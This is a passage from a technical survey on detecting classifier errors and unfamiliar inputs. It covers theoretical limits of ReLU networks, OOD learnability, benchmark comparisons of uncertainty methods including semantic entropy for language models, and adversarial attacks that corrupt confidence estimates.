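Hein and his co-authors ran into this with their own remedy. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images. For each one, the training program searched nearby for the variation with the highest confidence and adjusted the network to be less sure of it. They then repeated the scaling test:

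| | MNIST (digits) | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor for 99.9% confidence, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, noise training | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Clipped images above 95%, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Clipped images above 95%, noise training | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Noise training helped a lot within the valid range, except on the house numbers. But the networks still reached 99.9% confidence on all four image sets when the factor was large enough. The benefit also varied across real photographs. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, it stayed at 0.76.

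The overconfidence comes from the architecture, since other classifiers behave differently. A radial basis function network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each training example. Far from all the examples every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the probabilities are nearly equal. Hein and his co-authors worked out how far is far enough. With K classes, bumps of the form exp(−γ × distance²) and a largest total weight difference A between two classes, every probability lies within ε of 1/K if

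(distance to the nearest training example)² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, the probabilities are within 0.01 of one half at a distance of 2.5. They knew of no class of neural networks with a similar guarantee and called finding one an important open problem.

### Scores that average several models

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examines whether ensembles escape the theorem, since their members could disagree far from the data even if each is certain. It considers four scores: the largest softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities between members, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' separate predictions, and is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. The proof also covers Monte Carlo dropout.

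They let a single feature grow and held the others fixed, instead of scaling the whole input, as when one value in a patient's record is wildly wrong. Each member eventually enters a region of its own and stays there. If that region's weight matrix contains no zeros, every feature affects every logit, and all the logits go to plus or minus infinity or, in rarer cases, grow in step. The softmax output then settles, and they proved that all four scores converge to fixed values.

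The fixed value need not be low. Suppose that four networks each become certain of one of two classes as the feature grows. Each network's own entropy is then zero, so the ensemble's mutual information equals its entropy. Both are zero if all four networks choose the same class, 81% of the maximum if they split three to one, and 100% if they split two to two. A system with this ensemble would therefore accept distant inputs in directions where the networks agree and reject them where the networks split, and a reading a thousand times too high may get the same score as one ten times too high.

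Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models can't reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs. This follows for a single network, because its confidence goes to 1 under a further mild condition. For an ensemble, the theorem shows only that the score need not rise with distance. Whether the ensemble accepts the input depends on how differently its members extrapolate. In their experiments on synthetic data with two interlocking half-moon classes, an ordinary ensemble had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. An ensemble trained to keep its members diverse showed much less of this.

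The condition on the weights fails where a boundary between classes runs parallel to the growing feature. In one of their plotted networks, about 6.3% of the points had a weight matrix with a zero in it. They also left open the cases of discrete features, which can't grow without limit, and networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU now popular in large models. The proof by Hein and his co-authors doesn't cover the attention layers of transformers either, because they are not piecewise linear.

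### Unfamiliar inputs close to the data

A photograph of an unknown animal is nowhere near infinity, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason why detectors fail on such images. Feature-based detectors measure whether the network's internal representation of an input is far from those of the training data, while logit-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

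In one construction, Li and her co-authors trained an image classifier on three classes from CIFAR-10 (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then showed it dogs. To tell cats from airplanes and trucks, a network can rely on fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have. The training doesn't reward it for learning what separates a cat from a dog. In feature space, the dogs largely overlapped with the cats. They then scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest class centre adjusted for how widely the training features spread in each direction. The AUROC for separating dogs from the three known classes was 0.537, barely better than chance.

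A better distance formula cannot fully fix this. If a dog and a cat have the same features, any score computed from those features is the same for both. This includes logit scores, because the logits are computed from the last layer's features.

Li and colleagues estimated how much error is unavoidable in larger networks, using four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each classifier they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both ImageNet and the out-of-distribution set, which no real detector would have. Even the oracle could not separate the two cleanly on the harder sets, and they call its shortfall in AUROC irreducible. That is probably too strong, because a non-linear oracle might separate features that a linear one cannot. The error is strictly irreducible only where features from the two sets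 coincide.

They also found that most directions in feature space are irrelevant for detecting a given kind of unfamiliar input, and that including them in the distance causes errors by obscuring the useful ones. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the out-of-distribution images to choose the directions, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others. An engineer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

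Logit scores can also make the opposite error and flag a familiar but ambiguous image. This may be the right decision if the quantifier is meant to catch wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs. The dog is a more serious problem even for such a quantifier, because the output "cat" is both wrong and confident.

Li and her co-authors argue that ensembles, larger models and training with example outliers don't remove the mismatch, though they grant that existing detectors do reasonably well on some benchmarks. Their argument is best read as a proof that a classifier's features can lack the information a detector needs, together with experiments in which the features do lack it.

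### When detection can be learned

A detector that doesn't rely on a classifier's features might do better. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask what any learning method can achieve if it sees only examples from the training source. They fix a set of possible pairs of sources, each with one familiar source and one unfamiliar source. They call detection learnable over that set if some method's expected loss approaches the lowest possible loss as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set.

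If the set contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all available detectors accept the same inputs. One obstacle is overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar sources. Suppose that one type of image makes up 10% of the familiar source and 20% of the unfamiliar one, and that a detector can tell all other images apart. If 20% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, accepting the shared type causes errors on 4% of all inputs, and rejecting it causes errors on 8%. If half of the inputs are unfamiliar, accepting it causes errors on 10%, and rejecting it causes errors on 5%. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the training data don't show.

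Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the two sources never produce the same input. For fully connected ReLU networks, detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs of sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour, so a guarantee that depends on the number being finite is of no practical use.

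They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. If the training data can come from only a finite number of sources and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, some detector is nearly the best possible both on that source and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. To check this, an engineer must first specify which unfamiliar sources are possible.

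A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves corresponding impossibility results when the goal is the best AUROC instead of the lowest loss. Judging a detector by how well it ranks inputs therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty.

The most useful positive result requires a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a learner that accepts an input only if no unfamiliar source consistent with the training data could have produced it. If an engineer knows that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones, the learner accepts everything within τ of some training example and rejects the rest. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input. At first it also rejects familiar inputs,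 but the share it rejects falls towards zero as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

Without a known gap, an unfamiliar input could lie arbitrarily close to a training example, so the rule has no safe radius. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that non-overlap alone then doesn't make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition of learnability in which the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown source. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and his co-authors. Even without a known gap, detection of non-overlapping sources becomes learnable if the probability density of one of them is smooth enough.

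Under the weaker definition, nobody can state in advance how many examples will be enough, which is a practical problem for a safety argument. A fixed number exists if there is a gap and the familiar region has a known maximum size. But even then, the value of τ is an assumption about inputs the engineer has not seen, and no amount of familiar data can confirm it.

### A classifier with a proved cap

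Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, offer a constructive answer to the overconfidence of ReLU networks. They keep the network but combine its softmax output with two density models, which estimate how likely an input is under the training data and under "non-data". For the non-data they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a very large collection of small pictures. With M classes, the confidence in class y is

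(s × D + λ × N / M) / (D + λ × N),

where s is the network's softmax output for y, D is the density of the input under the data model, N is its density under the non-data model, and λ is the assumed ratio of non-data to data, which they set to 1. If D is much larger than N, the result is close to s. If N is much larger, it is close to 1/M, whatever the network outputs. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the classifier gives the same answers as the network alone.

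Each density model is a sum of bell curves, and Meinke and Hein used 100 curves per model. The guarantee requires every non-data curve to be wider than every data curve, so that far from the training examples the data density D shrinks much faster than the non-data density N. They derived an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class can have a probability above (1 + ε)/M, where M is the number of classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the cap is 11%, so any sensible confidence threshold rejects an input beyond that distance.

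In the blood test example, suppose the data density is a bell curve centred on a reading of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the non-data density is a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10.

| Reading | Confidence, network alone | Confidence with densities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 82.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 76.2% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 50.0% |
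| 20 | 99.999999% | 50.0% |

A system that requires a confidence of 80% now accepts readings of 1 and 3 and rejects the other four, including the absurd ones.

They also proved a bound for all inputs within a given radius of a point. It uses the highest value D can have in that ball, the lowest value N can have, and a softmax output of 1. If the resulting ratio of D to λN is 0.01 and there are ten classes, no input in the ball can have a confidence above 10.9%. The bound resembles the certificates other researchers have developed against small alterations of an image, but it limits the confidence, whereas those guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

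Meinke and Hein used these balls to test other detectors. They started from noise images around which their own classifier's confidence was guaranteed to be below 1.1/M, and searched each ball for the image on which a detector's confidence was highest. Every other method failed on at least one data set, meaning that the search found an image to which the detector gave higher confidence than to a typical image from the training source.

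The cap depends on distance, so it barely limits confidence on unfamiliar inputs near the data. Suppose the blood test's training patients were all adults, and a reading of 3 is normal in a child. The classifier then labels a healthy child with that reading as diseased, with 82.7% confidence, just as it would an adult. The formula would cap confidence at 93% for that reading.

The dogs in the experiment by Li and her co-authors are a similar case. The density models compare pixel values, and photographs of cats and dogs have similar colours, backgrounds and outlines, so a hundred bell curves are unlikely to separate them. Training on the tiny images may still lower the network's confidence on some nearby unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

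### Possibility and frequency

None of these proofs shows how often failures occur. The theorem about ReLU networks holds for almost every direction in the input space, but it doesn't establish which inputs a hospital will receive. A laboratory may see a reading of 20 every day or once in ten years. Unlearnability means that no method succeeds at a common rate over a whole set of sources, some of which may never occur. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better than the theory implies because real data and the benchmarks have favourable properties.

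A negative proof is still useful to someone assessing a system, because one counterexample disproves a general claim. If a manufacturer argues that its ReLU classifier is safe on unfamiliar inputs because its softmax confidence drops far from the training data, the argument is wrong, however good the test results are. The manufacturer would have to add a component that enforces the drop, such as the density models, or show that such inputs can't reach the classifier.

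Neither kind of proof establishes how confident a classifier will be on unfamiliar inputs near the training data. A cat classifier's features may or may not distinguish dogs from cats, depending on what else the classifier had to learn, and the only way to find out is to test it on dogs.

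## Benchmark experiments on mistakes and changed conditions

Most published tests of quantifiers use public image collections. Researchers corrupt the images with noise or blur, or add images from another source, and count how many wrong outputs the quantifier lets through.

In 2019, Ovadia and co-authors ran an early comparison on corrupted inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that temperature scaling works on data like the training data but often fails under even moderate shift. For example, suppose a two-class network reports 99% confidence on clear images but is right 90% of the time. A temperature fitted on those images lowers the reported confidence to 90%. In fog, the network reports 97% confidence but is right half the time, and the same temperature lowers the reported confidence only to 84%.

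### Four research traditions

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, pointed out that four groups of researchers were working on one problem under different names: misclassification detection, selective classification, out-of-distribution detection and predictive uncertainty. Each group had its own tests, so researchers rarely compared methods across groups. The out-of-distribution group tested only on new classes, and the other three tested almost entirely on data from the training source.

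They also explained how a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse. Suppose a quantifier requires retraining the network, and the retrained network makes 300 new errors, all so obvious that they get higher uncertainty scores than any correct output. In the worked example, which had 200 errors, the AUROC would rise from 0.875 to 0.95. The system would still miss the same 40 errors at the old threshold, and it would produce 300 fewer correct outputs.

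AURC accounts for the extra errors, so Jaeger and colleagues ranked methods by it. They used data sets from research on robustness, including tissue slides and photographs from wildlife cameras, in which the test images differ from the training images in realistic ways. They also applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested networks on classes absent from training. The plain softmax score did better overall than the other methods, which included entropy, three scores based on 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout, and methods that learn during training when to withhold an answer.

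Three of the 2022 study's four authors later worked with Traub on the paper that criticises AURC, so the study's exact ranking of methods shouldn't be relied on much. Its broader result, that elaborate methods often fail to beat the softmax score, is better supported, including by two benchmarks from 2026.

### The distance from a perfect quantifier

In 2025, Rabanser and Papernot asked in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* why real quantifiers fall short of a perfect one, which would accept every right output before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy is a, a perfect quantifier accepts no wrong outputs up to a coverage of a. At a higher coverage c, it has to accept some, and the accuracy on accepted inputs is a / c. The selective-classification gap is the difference between the perfect quantifier's accuracy on accepted inputs and the real one's at the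 same coverage.

In the worked example, the classifier is right on 98% of inputs and the coverage is 93.5%, so a perfect quantifier would accept no misclassified inputs. The actual accuracy on accepted inputs is 99.57%, which is 0.43 percentage points below perfect. This gap equals the selective risk, as it always does when coverage is no higher than accuracy.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

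- **Ambiguity.** Some accepted inputs have no certain answer. Repeated labels and training methods that tolerate label noise can help.
- **A limited classifier.** It gets inputs wrong that the best possible classifier would get right. A larger model can help.
- **Ranking.** The score puts some likely errors ahead of inputs that the classifier probably gets right.
- **Sampling.** A finite test set gives an imprecise estimate. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of test inputs, so halving it takes four times as many.
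- **Everything else**, including imperfect training and distribution shift.

The sum is an upper limit, and one change to a system can affect several terms. The formula for the second term also seems to need a correction. It compares the classifier's chance of being right with the probability of class 1, but that probability should be replaced by the best classifier's chance of being right. If every input has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always answers 1, it is right 10% of the time, and the gap at 10% coverage is 90 points. Before sampling error, the printed formula gives a limit of 10 points, which is too low, and the corrected formula gives 90.

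Temperature scaling hardly affects the ranking term. With two classes, it never changes the order of the softmax scores. With more classes it can, because the score depends on how many rivals are close behind the leading class:

| Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 10, 0 | 73.1% | 62.1% |
| 1.75, 0, 0 | 74.2% | 54.5% |

The second input ranks higher before scaling and lower afterwards. Such swaps do not necessarily improve the ranking, because the temperature is chosen to make the probabilities accurate on average. In experiments on synthetic data and on vision and language benchmarks, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Better ranking required information the original score lacked, such as the network's features or the predictions of other models.

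Distribution shift adds to the gap separately. Collecting more test data from the original source makes the estimate more precise for that source, but not for others. Rabanser and Papernot recommend adapting the model to the new conditions, or giving more weight to training examples that resemble them. Both require some knowledge of what those conditions will be.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

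Lehmann and colleagues studied models that had not been adapted. They used 16 encoders, programs that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its features for four tasks with 10 to 45 classes each. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity.

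On clean images, deferring the least confident 10% of outputs raised the accuracy of the rest. As image corruption became more severe, the average benefit fell to about zero. It turned slightly negative for the random baseline under cloud and for three satellite encoders under noise, so the deferred outputs in those cases were right more often than the accepted ones.

Part of this decline arises because deferring 10% of inputs can raise a low accuracy only slightly. If a classifier is right 15% of the time, even a perfect quantifier can raise its accuracy only to 15 / 90, or 16.7%. The third column below gives this maximum accuracy for each condition. The excess AURC is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, and the last column converts it into the relative AURC (0 is perfect and 1 is random). Both columns are approximate because they use accuracies averaged over all encoders and tasks.

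| Condition | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gain from deferring 10% | Excess AURC | Relative AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Heaviest blur | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.42 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.71 |

The ranking got much worse, but under cloud it was still better than random on average. At level 5, where cloud covers every pixel, the system should defer nearly every input. Deferring a fixed 10% can't achieve this, whatever score is used, but a fixed confidence threshold could if confidence fell as far as accuracy did.

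Confidence fell less than accuracy as severity rose, so nearly all the encoders became more overconfident. At cloud level 3, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for those trained on everyday photographs, although the two groups had been about equally well calibrated on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues found that corrupting the images changed the satellite encoders' features less, which may have kept the classifier's confidence high. This is only a correlation, and Panopticon, a satellite encoder whose features also changed little, was the least overconfident of all.

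Three common remedies did not solve the problem:

- Temperature scaling on clean images left the satellite encoders' calibration error at cloud level 3 almost the same (0.400 before and 0.403 after).
- Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped somewhat at level 3, but for one encoder they made calibration worse at level 5. All five classifiers shared an encoder, so none could use information that the encoder had discarded.
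- A Gaussian process, which represents a range of possible classifiers instead of a single one, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud. It also tripled the error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Choosing the encoder that is best calibrated on clean images doesn't help much either. The encoders' calibration rankings on clean images and at cloud level 3 had a Kendall's τ of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no association. Their accuracy rankings had a τ of 0.39.

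The study used artificial corruptions and didn't retrain any encoder for its task, though retraining might change the results. It also tested rejection only with the classifier's own confidence. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using the encoder's features instead, since these do change under corruption.

### CANARY and the blind spot of softmax confidence

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tried to add the information in a network's features to the softmax score. The image classifier ViT-B/16 represents each image by 768 numbers, its features, in a late layer, and the largest softmax probability reduces these to one number. Around any image, this probability changes fastest along one direction in feature space. Small movements in the 767 directions at right angles to it leave the probability almost unchanged, so an image can be unusual in many ways without lowering the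 network's confidence.

The figure of 767 is less serious than it sounds, because any score that reduces 768 numbers to one has the same property, including the one Shin and Kim propose. The directions that the softmax score ignores matter only if errors tend to show up in them, and Shin and Kim acknowledge that only experiments can determine this.

Their experiments explain why earlier scores based on features often gave disappointing results. Comparing an image with its own predicted class, instead of with all the training images, raised the AUROC of such a score by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone. When they combined it with the softmax score, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because the comparison mostly measured how clearly the image belonged to its class, which the softmax score already showed.

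CANARY, their repair, therefore removes the directions that mainly separate the classes and looks at what is left:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most.
2. Remove those directions from each image's features. The remainder is called the residual.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
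4. Convert this distance to a typicality score s, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. Convert the softmax probability in the same way to m, the share that have a lower probability.
5. Compute w × ln(m) + (1 − w) × ln(s), and reject the image if the result is too low. The weight w comes from tests on ordinary validation images, and ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 in the main experiments.

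Suppose w is 0.9 and two images both have m = 0.6. If s is 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second, their scores are −0.53 and −0.92. An image with s = 0.5 would need m = 0.39 to score as low as the second. An atypical residual can therefore lower an image's confidence considerably, but the softmax score still has the most weight.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks, each with 77 altered versions of ImageNet, for a total of 385 comparisons. CANARY was at least as good as the softmax score in 382 of them by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its largest shortfall in AUROC was 0.0002. None of the 19 other methods was nearly as consistent. Some scores based on features alone did worse than chance at ranking ViT-B/16's errors.

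The gains are small, though. The table gives averages over the 77 altered versions for three of the networks.

| Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, CANARY | AUGRC, softmax | AUGRC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 9.82% | 9.80% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 | 9.61% | 9.51% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 15.53% | 15.33% |

For EfficientNet-B4, the network with the weakest softmax score, CANARY prevents about two of the 155 accepted errors per 1,000 inputs, averaged over all coverages. It helps more on natural shifts, such as unusual photographs and drawings of familiar objects, but only 10 of the 385 comparisons involve those. The other 375 apply 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths, so they are far from independent.

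The improvement was largest where the softmax score was worst. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same structure but different final training, the one with the weaker softmax score gained 0.42 points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08. A developer can therefore use ordinary validation data to estimate the benefit, although Shin and Kim have no proof that the pattern will hold elsewhere.

CANARY can't detect an error if the image's residual also looks typical of the wrong class. This could happen with the dogs that Li and her co-authors showed to a cat classifier, if the dogs' residuals also resemble those of cats.

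### The probly rankings

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used one software package to compare a wider range of quantifiers. They applied 23 methods to ImageNet with a ResNet50 network and repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network.

For selective prediction, they rejected a growing share of test images and averaged the accuracy on the rest. For out-of-distribution detection, they measured the AUROC for separating ordinary images from those in near and far sets. Near sets contain classes similar to the known ones, while far sets contain very different images, such as textures. Higher is better in every column of this selection from their ImageNet results.

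| Method | Selective prediction | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| DDU (density of features) | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Evidential (EDL) | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
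| Evidential (PostNet) | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

A credal method represents a prediction as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Several credal methods in the comparison start from an ensemble. Hofman and colleagues think that for selective prediction, how the ensemble is built matters more than how the method represents uncertainty.

In selective prediction, only six of the 23 methods beat the unmodified network, and two tied with it. The deep ensemble came first, lowering the average error on accepted images from 7.3% to 6.5%. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the error from 0.7% to 0.3%, a much larger proportional reduction. Part of the improvement may come from the ensemble classifying images more accurately, because this measure depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

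Temperature scaling performed worse than the unmodified network on ImageNet and slightly better on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result is odd because temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. Either it worsened the ranking of the inputs, or the networks differed in some other way.

More methods beat the unmodified network at detecting out-of-distribution images, but methods that did well on one task didn't always do well on another. DDU scored higher than the network on far sets but much lower on near ones. On CIFAR-10, a sub-ensemble, whose members share most of one network, had a good selective prediction score (0.994) but an AUROC of about 0.5 on both near and far sets, which is no better than guessing.

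All the selective prediction tests used images from the same source as the training data, so they don't show which method would reject errors best in fog. The order may differ there, since the rankings changed in the satellite study.

### Wrappers around black-box classifiers

Combining several imperfect scores is another way to catch errors that one score misses. SPROUT, a program that Zoppi and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for any classifier, using only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) describe and test an extended version in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*.

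SPROUT can compute nine kinds of uncertainty measure. These include the softmax score, entropy, how many features of an input lie outside their usual range, whether other classifiers agree with the answer, and how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the input. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, usually poorly if the input is unlike its training data. A second classifier, usually called an adjudicator, uses all these measures to determine whether to reject the output.

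The adjudicator takes only uncertainty measures as input, so it can be trained on one task and applied to another. Khokhar and colleagues used 31 tabular data sets covering network intrusions, attacks on fingerprint and voice recognition, failing hard disks and industrial sensors. They trained an adjudicator on the measures from nine classifiers applied to 26 of these, more than 13 million rows in all, and tested it on the other five. They repeated this with five different choices of test sets. They also built monitors for classifiers trained without labels and for image classifiers.

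SPROUT consistently rejected a significant share of the wrong outputs, and in some cases all of them. This is the most favourable kind of result a benchmark can give, but to judge it a reader also needs to know what share of the rejected outputs were really wrong. Khokhar and colleagues define a measure for this, as well as one for the drop in errors, which is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects. A monitor that rejected every input in the worked example would achieve a 100% drop in errors, but only 2% of the outputs it rejected would be wrong.

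The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of errors in the test. If a monitor catches all 30 errors in a test, and future errors are like those 30, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. With 300 errors, all caught, the limit falls to 1%. The classifiers that look safest because they make the fewest mistakes therefore provide the weakest evidence about their monitors.

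Testing on other data sets is a strength of the design, but it does not test performance under shift, because the researchers train the classifier and several of the measures on one part of each new data set and test on another part of the same set. In at least one case, the test set was probably not new to the adjudicator either. In Khokhar and colleagues' example, the test group includes hard-disk data from 2020, while the training group includes a combined set for 2017 to 2020. The combined set has 132,155 rows and the four yearly sets total 132,161, so they seem to contain almost the same data.

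A wrapper is one of several ways to build a classifier that withholds doubtful outputs. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues compared nine designs, most adapted from fault-tolerant software, on tabular data and images. They report that these designs can reject most wrong outputs. A design that screens inputs suits systems that can tolerate more rejections, while recovery blocks are better if accuracy matters most. A recovery block switches to a backup when a check rejects the first answer, so some inputs that would otherwise need a fallback still get a classification.

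Designs that use several classifiers rely on the classifiers making different mistakes. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* uses a measure called double fault, the share of inputs that all the classifiers get wrong. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 5% of inputs. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.0125% of inputs. If 3% of inputs are so hard that all three get them wrong, double fault is at least 240 times as high.

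### Language models

The same problem affects uncertainty scores for language models, which produce free text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Hofman and colleagues' package includes semantic entropy, a widely used score. To compute it, the program asks the model the same question several times, uses a second model to group the answers by meaning regardless of wording, and calculates the entropy of the groups.

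If ten answers all have the same meaning, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is ln 2, or 0.69. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Suppose a model has learned an outdated drug dose and gives it all ten times. The score is 0, and the system accepts the answer. If the model gives the right dose five times and the other five times says that the dose depends on the patient's weight, the score is 0.69, and the system may reject the answer.

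Spectral entropy, another score in the package, measures how much the answers vary by comparing their positions in a space that represents meaning, without sorting them into groups. It also depends only on the answers, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. Hofman and colleagues also describe a way to separate uncertainty caused by an unclear question from other uncertainty, which could help with the second case but not the first.

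Consistency can still be useful evidence, because a model that guesses is likely to give different answers each time, and rejecting those answers removes some errors. How many errors remain depends on how often the model is consistently wrong, which may differ between a general quiz and questions about rare diseases. A test for medical use would have to measure the missed errors for each kind of question, using reference answers from a source other than the model. Checking one model's answers with another model helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

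### How benchmarks choose their conditions

Benchmarks, like the negative proofs, can disprove general claims. The satellite study disproves the claim that softmax confidence can be used to detect bad images whatever the cause. Benchmarks also show which methods are worth trying. So far, ensembles and combinations that include the softmax score have done better than most single alternatives.

Benchmark experiments can't show a system's error rate in use, because the researcher decides how often each condition occurs. Suppose a quantifier leaves a residual error rate of 0.4% in clear weather and 6% in fog. A benchmark with equal numbers of clear and foggy images gives an average of 3.2%. The rate would be 0.46% in a place with fog 1% of the time and 2.1% in a place with fog 30% of the time. The benchmark average is too high for both places, and it would be too low for a place with fog more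 than half the time. An engineer who has separate figures for each condition can calculate the rate for a particular place, but only if the fog in the benchmark resembles the fog there.

Artificial corruptions make that resemblance hard to judge. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the density of their artificial clouds separately for each data set, so level 3 represents a comparable loss of quality within a data set, not a particular kind of weather. Their blur has the same width in pixels in every data set, but a pixel covers more ground in some data sets than in others.

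Real conditions also combine. Fifteen corruptions at five strengths give 75 conditions if they occur one at a time, and 2,625 if in pairs. A camera can have a dirty lens in low sun on a wet road, and the objects in front of it can change as well. Nobody can test every combination, and some conditions a system will meet, such as a new type of vehicle or a scanner that doesn't exist yet, can't be in any current test set.

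## Deliberately altered inputs and proofs of resistance

An opponent can choose inputs because the quantifier fails on them, whereas fog occurs regardless of how the quantifier works. Suppose one in 10,000 small changes to an image makes a classifier give a wrong answer with low uncertainty. Random camera noise would almost never produce such a change, so these failures would barely raise the average rate of missed errors. But an opponent needs only one such change, so the relevant figure is the worst result over all the changes the opponent can make.

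### What the opponent can change

An opponent who could replace the whole image could get any answer, so anyone claiming resistance has to specify which changes the opponent can make. Most research assumes the opponent can make small changes to the numbers in the input, but can't change the network, the threshold or the object in front of the camera. One common limit is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, each value can move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Another option is to limit the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This allows large changes to a few pixels or tiny changes to many.

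Studies also differ in what they assume the opponent knows. A white-box opponent has the network itself, while a black-box opponent can only submit inputs and see the answers. The opponent may try to get a wrong output accepted or a right one rejected. Forcing a rejection can also be dangerous, because a car that makes an emergency stop after each rejection is not safe if someone else can trigger the stop.

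### Corrupted confidence at unchanged accuracy

An attacker can make rejection useless without changing any of a network's answers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv altered ImageNet images so that networks became less confident in their right answers and more confident in their wrong ones. The table shows the black-box results when each pixel value could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns convert the paper's AURC values into relative AURC, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

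| Network | Accuracy, before and after | AURC before | AURC after | Relative AURC before | Relative AURC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.457 | 0.18 | 2.04 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.067 | 0.360 | 0.19 | 1.66 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 0.069 | 0.301 | 0.21 | 1.40 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.090 | 0.318 | 0.19 | 1.15 |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 0.081 | 0.298 | 0.18 | 1.15 |

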